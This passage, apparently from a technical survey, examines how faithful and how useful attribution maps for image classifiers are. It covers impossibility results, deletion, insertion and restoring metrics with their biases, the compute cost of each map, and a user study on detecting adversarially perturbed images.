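In the worst case over possible networks, using the attribution to infer how a network behaves near the image is no better than guessing. The proof holds any given local behaviour fixed and changes the function elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value. Two networks can therefore behave in opposite ways near the image and have the same attribution. This only requires networks flexible enough to represent such changes, and ordinary ReLU networks are.

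The theorem as stated doesn't cover the ACE, because the pixels' ACEs need not sum to any particular value. But its proof uses only sums of one-pixel functions. For such a sum, a pixel's ACE is that pixel's term minus the term's average over the pixel's range. With a uniform baseline, this is the quantity the proof adjusts, so the same construction applies to a single ACE value.

For example, let one network's output equal the pixel value $x$, and let another's rise as $3x$ up to 0.5 and then fall as $2 - x$. At $x = 0.75$, the ACE is 0.25 in both networks ($0.75 - 0.5$ in the first and $1.25 - 1$ in the second), but a small increase in $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. The full ACE curves would distinguish the networks, but a map shows only one value per pixel. When pixels interact, even the full curve can fail to show how the output responds to a pixel, as it does for $x_2$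 in Goldstein and colleagues' function.

By the definition of a derivative, the gradient answers this question correctly if it isn't zero and the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a slightly different result, that for small enough changes the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a pixel. They also tested changes of up to 10% of a pixel's range on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked whether five methods, including plain gradients, could predict the direction of the output's response and whether it was unusually strong. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. On tabular data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data are simpler, so the slope at one point better predicts how the output changes further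 away.

Their alternative is to run the network on changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the goal is to detect an output change of 0.01 when a pixel moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random tries have a 92% chance of detecting it. For ten pixels that may have to change together, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to exceed 90%, and the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If both the clean and the attacked image are available, the change is already known, so measuring the effect of restoring a region takes only two runs.

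Other impossibility results concern correlated inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate values for individual inputs can't represent even some very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes giving values to groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant, shows that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. This matters if an explanation needs to hold after retraining. It matters less here, because an attack succeeds against one particular network, and that network's reliance on one pixel and not its neighbour is part of what we want to explain.

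### Deletion and insertion

Researchers most often compare maps with deletion and insertion scores. To compute the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image in the order of the map, highest first, and averages the probability of the predicted class $t$:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F_t\big(x \text{ with the top } k \text{ pixels removed}\big).$$

A low deletion score is good, since the probability should fall quickly. The insertion score starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. Both scores depend only on the ranking of the pixels, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*. They therefore don't show whether the effects on a map have the right size.

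These tests also favour methods that mask pixels. If a method ranks pixels by how far the output drops when they turn black, and the test then turns them black, the method and the test measure nearly the same thing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point for language models, where a method that sets inputs to zero should in theory score highest on such tests. Interactions between inputs can keep such a method from reaching the exact optimum, but it still has a general advantage.

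Schinagl and colleagues optimise the deletion and insertion scores directly. They train a second network to draw the maps, replacing the sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* warns that direct optimisation can score well on the insertion test by triggering computation in the network that the clean image doesn't support.

Blank regions are also a problem, because the network has rarely seen anything like them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often distinguish poorly between real attribution methods and random maps. Its metric fills the removed regions with realistic content instead of leaving them blank.

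In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) propose a test without blank regions. They attack the whole image with a single gradient-sign step that changes every value by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Then they restore pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the original probability returns. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of network and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Score-CAM weights channels by how the network's confidence changes when parts of the activations are removed.

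| Map | Restoring (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion on black (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 | 0.561 |
| Plain gradients | 0.544 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Score-CAM | 0.492 | 0.337 | 0.661 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 | 0.532 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.310 | 0.694 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.401 |
| Random values | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.302 |

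Random values scored better than Grad-CAM on the deletion test, and an edge detector scored better than plain gradients on the insertion test. Only the restoring test ranked random values last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Its rankings were also the most consistent across networks and datasets, though insertion on a blurred image was nearly as consistent.

But this test is also biased, in this case towards gradient-based methods. It uses the gradient to make the attack, and for a linear score, restoring a pixel undoes a change in the score proportional to the size of its gradient, so ranking pixels by gradient size is the best possible order. SmoothGrad and plain gradients would therefore be expected to do well, and their success doesn't show that they explain the classifier best in general. The test is appropriate for the narrower question of which pixels contribute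 most to the effect of a tiny gradient-sign attack.

### The cost of a map

The table compares the work for one grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. The numbers of steps and noisy copies come from Bilodeau and colleagues, and the ACE row assumes plain sampling with 1,000 images.

| Map | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward |
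| SmoothGrad, 100 noisy copies | 100 forward, 100 backward |
| Restoring 256 regions one at a time | 257 forward |
| Blacking out every pixel in turn | 50,177 forward |
| Change in every pixel's ACE under one attack | 100 million forward |

Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels at once. Schinagl and colleagues' network needs only one forward pass per map, but it requires training for each classifier first.

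The same shortcut can produce accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, which average over many images, because the slopes of these curves are averages of gradients. An experimenter runs a forward and a backward pass on each of 10,000 ordinary images, then sorts each pixel's gradients by that pixel's value. This gives approximate ALE curves for all 50,176 pixels with about 5,000 times fewer runs than the last row of the table. These curves aren't ACE curves, and they have gaps at values that a pixel never takes.

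### Do the maps help people?

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested maps on 320 lay users and 11 experts. Each user saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some users also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, a masking method that searches for the small region best able to preserve the network's confidence. Others saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, or three similar training images from the predicted class.

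The photographs came from ImageNet or from Stanford Dogs, its subset of 120 breeds. A third had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial. Nguyen and colleagues made the adversarial images with projected gradient descent. They used a fairly large perturbation limit of 16/255 because most weaker attacks stopped working once the images were saved as JPEG files. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

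| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and map of the salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, users' scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map, which used gradients, masking or no information about the classifier. On dogs, users of Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

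The pattern was similar for adversarial images. On ImageNet, users did best when shown similar training images. They were right 75% of the time, about four points more than with confidence alone, and the maps did as well as confidence alone or somewhat better. On dogs, users did best with confidence alone. Any added explanation tended to make them accept the wrong label, and a heatmap that covers a dog's body gives a lay user no reason to doubt the breed.

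Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common automatic scores predict how useful a map is. These scores measure how well a map overlaps with a box that people drew around the object. The correlation between the scores and users' accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero in all other cases.

The study leaves out plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, whose maps were too noisy to help users in a pilot. It asked people whether a label was wrong, not which pixels made it wrong. In a clear photograph of an everyday object, a person can see the error without any map, so even a perfect map of the perturbation might not have raised the scores. The experts did no better with Grad-CAM than with similar training images. On adversarial images, five experts using Grad-CAM judged 32 of 46 labels correctly (70%), while six who saw similar training images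 judged 47 of 64 correctly (73%). With so few people, that difference is too small to mean much.
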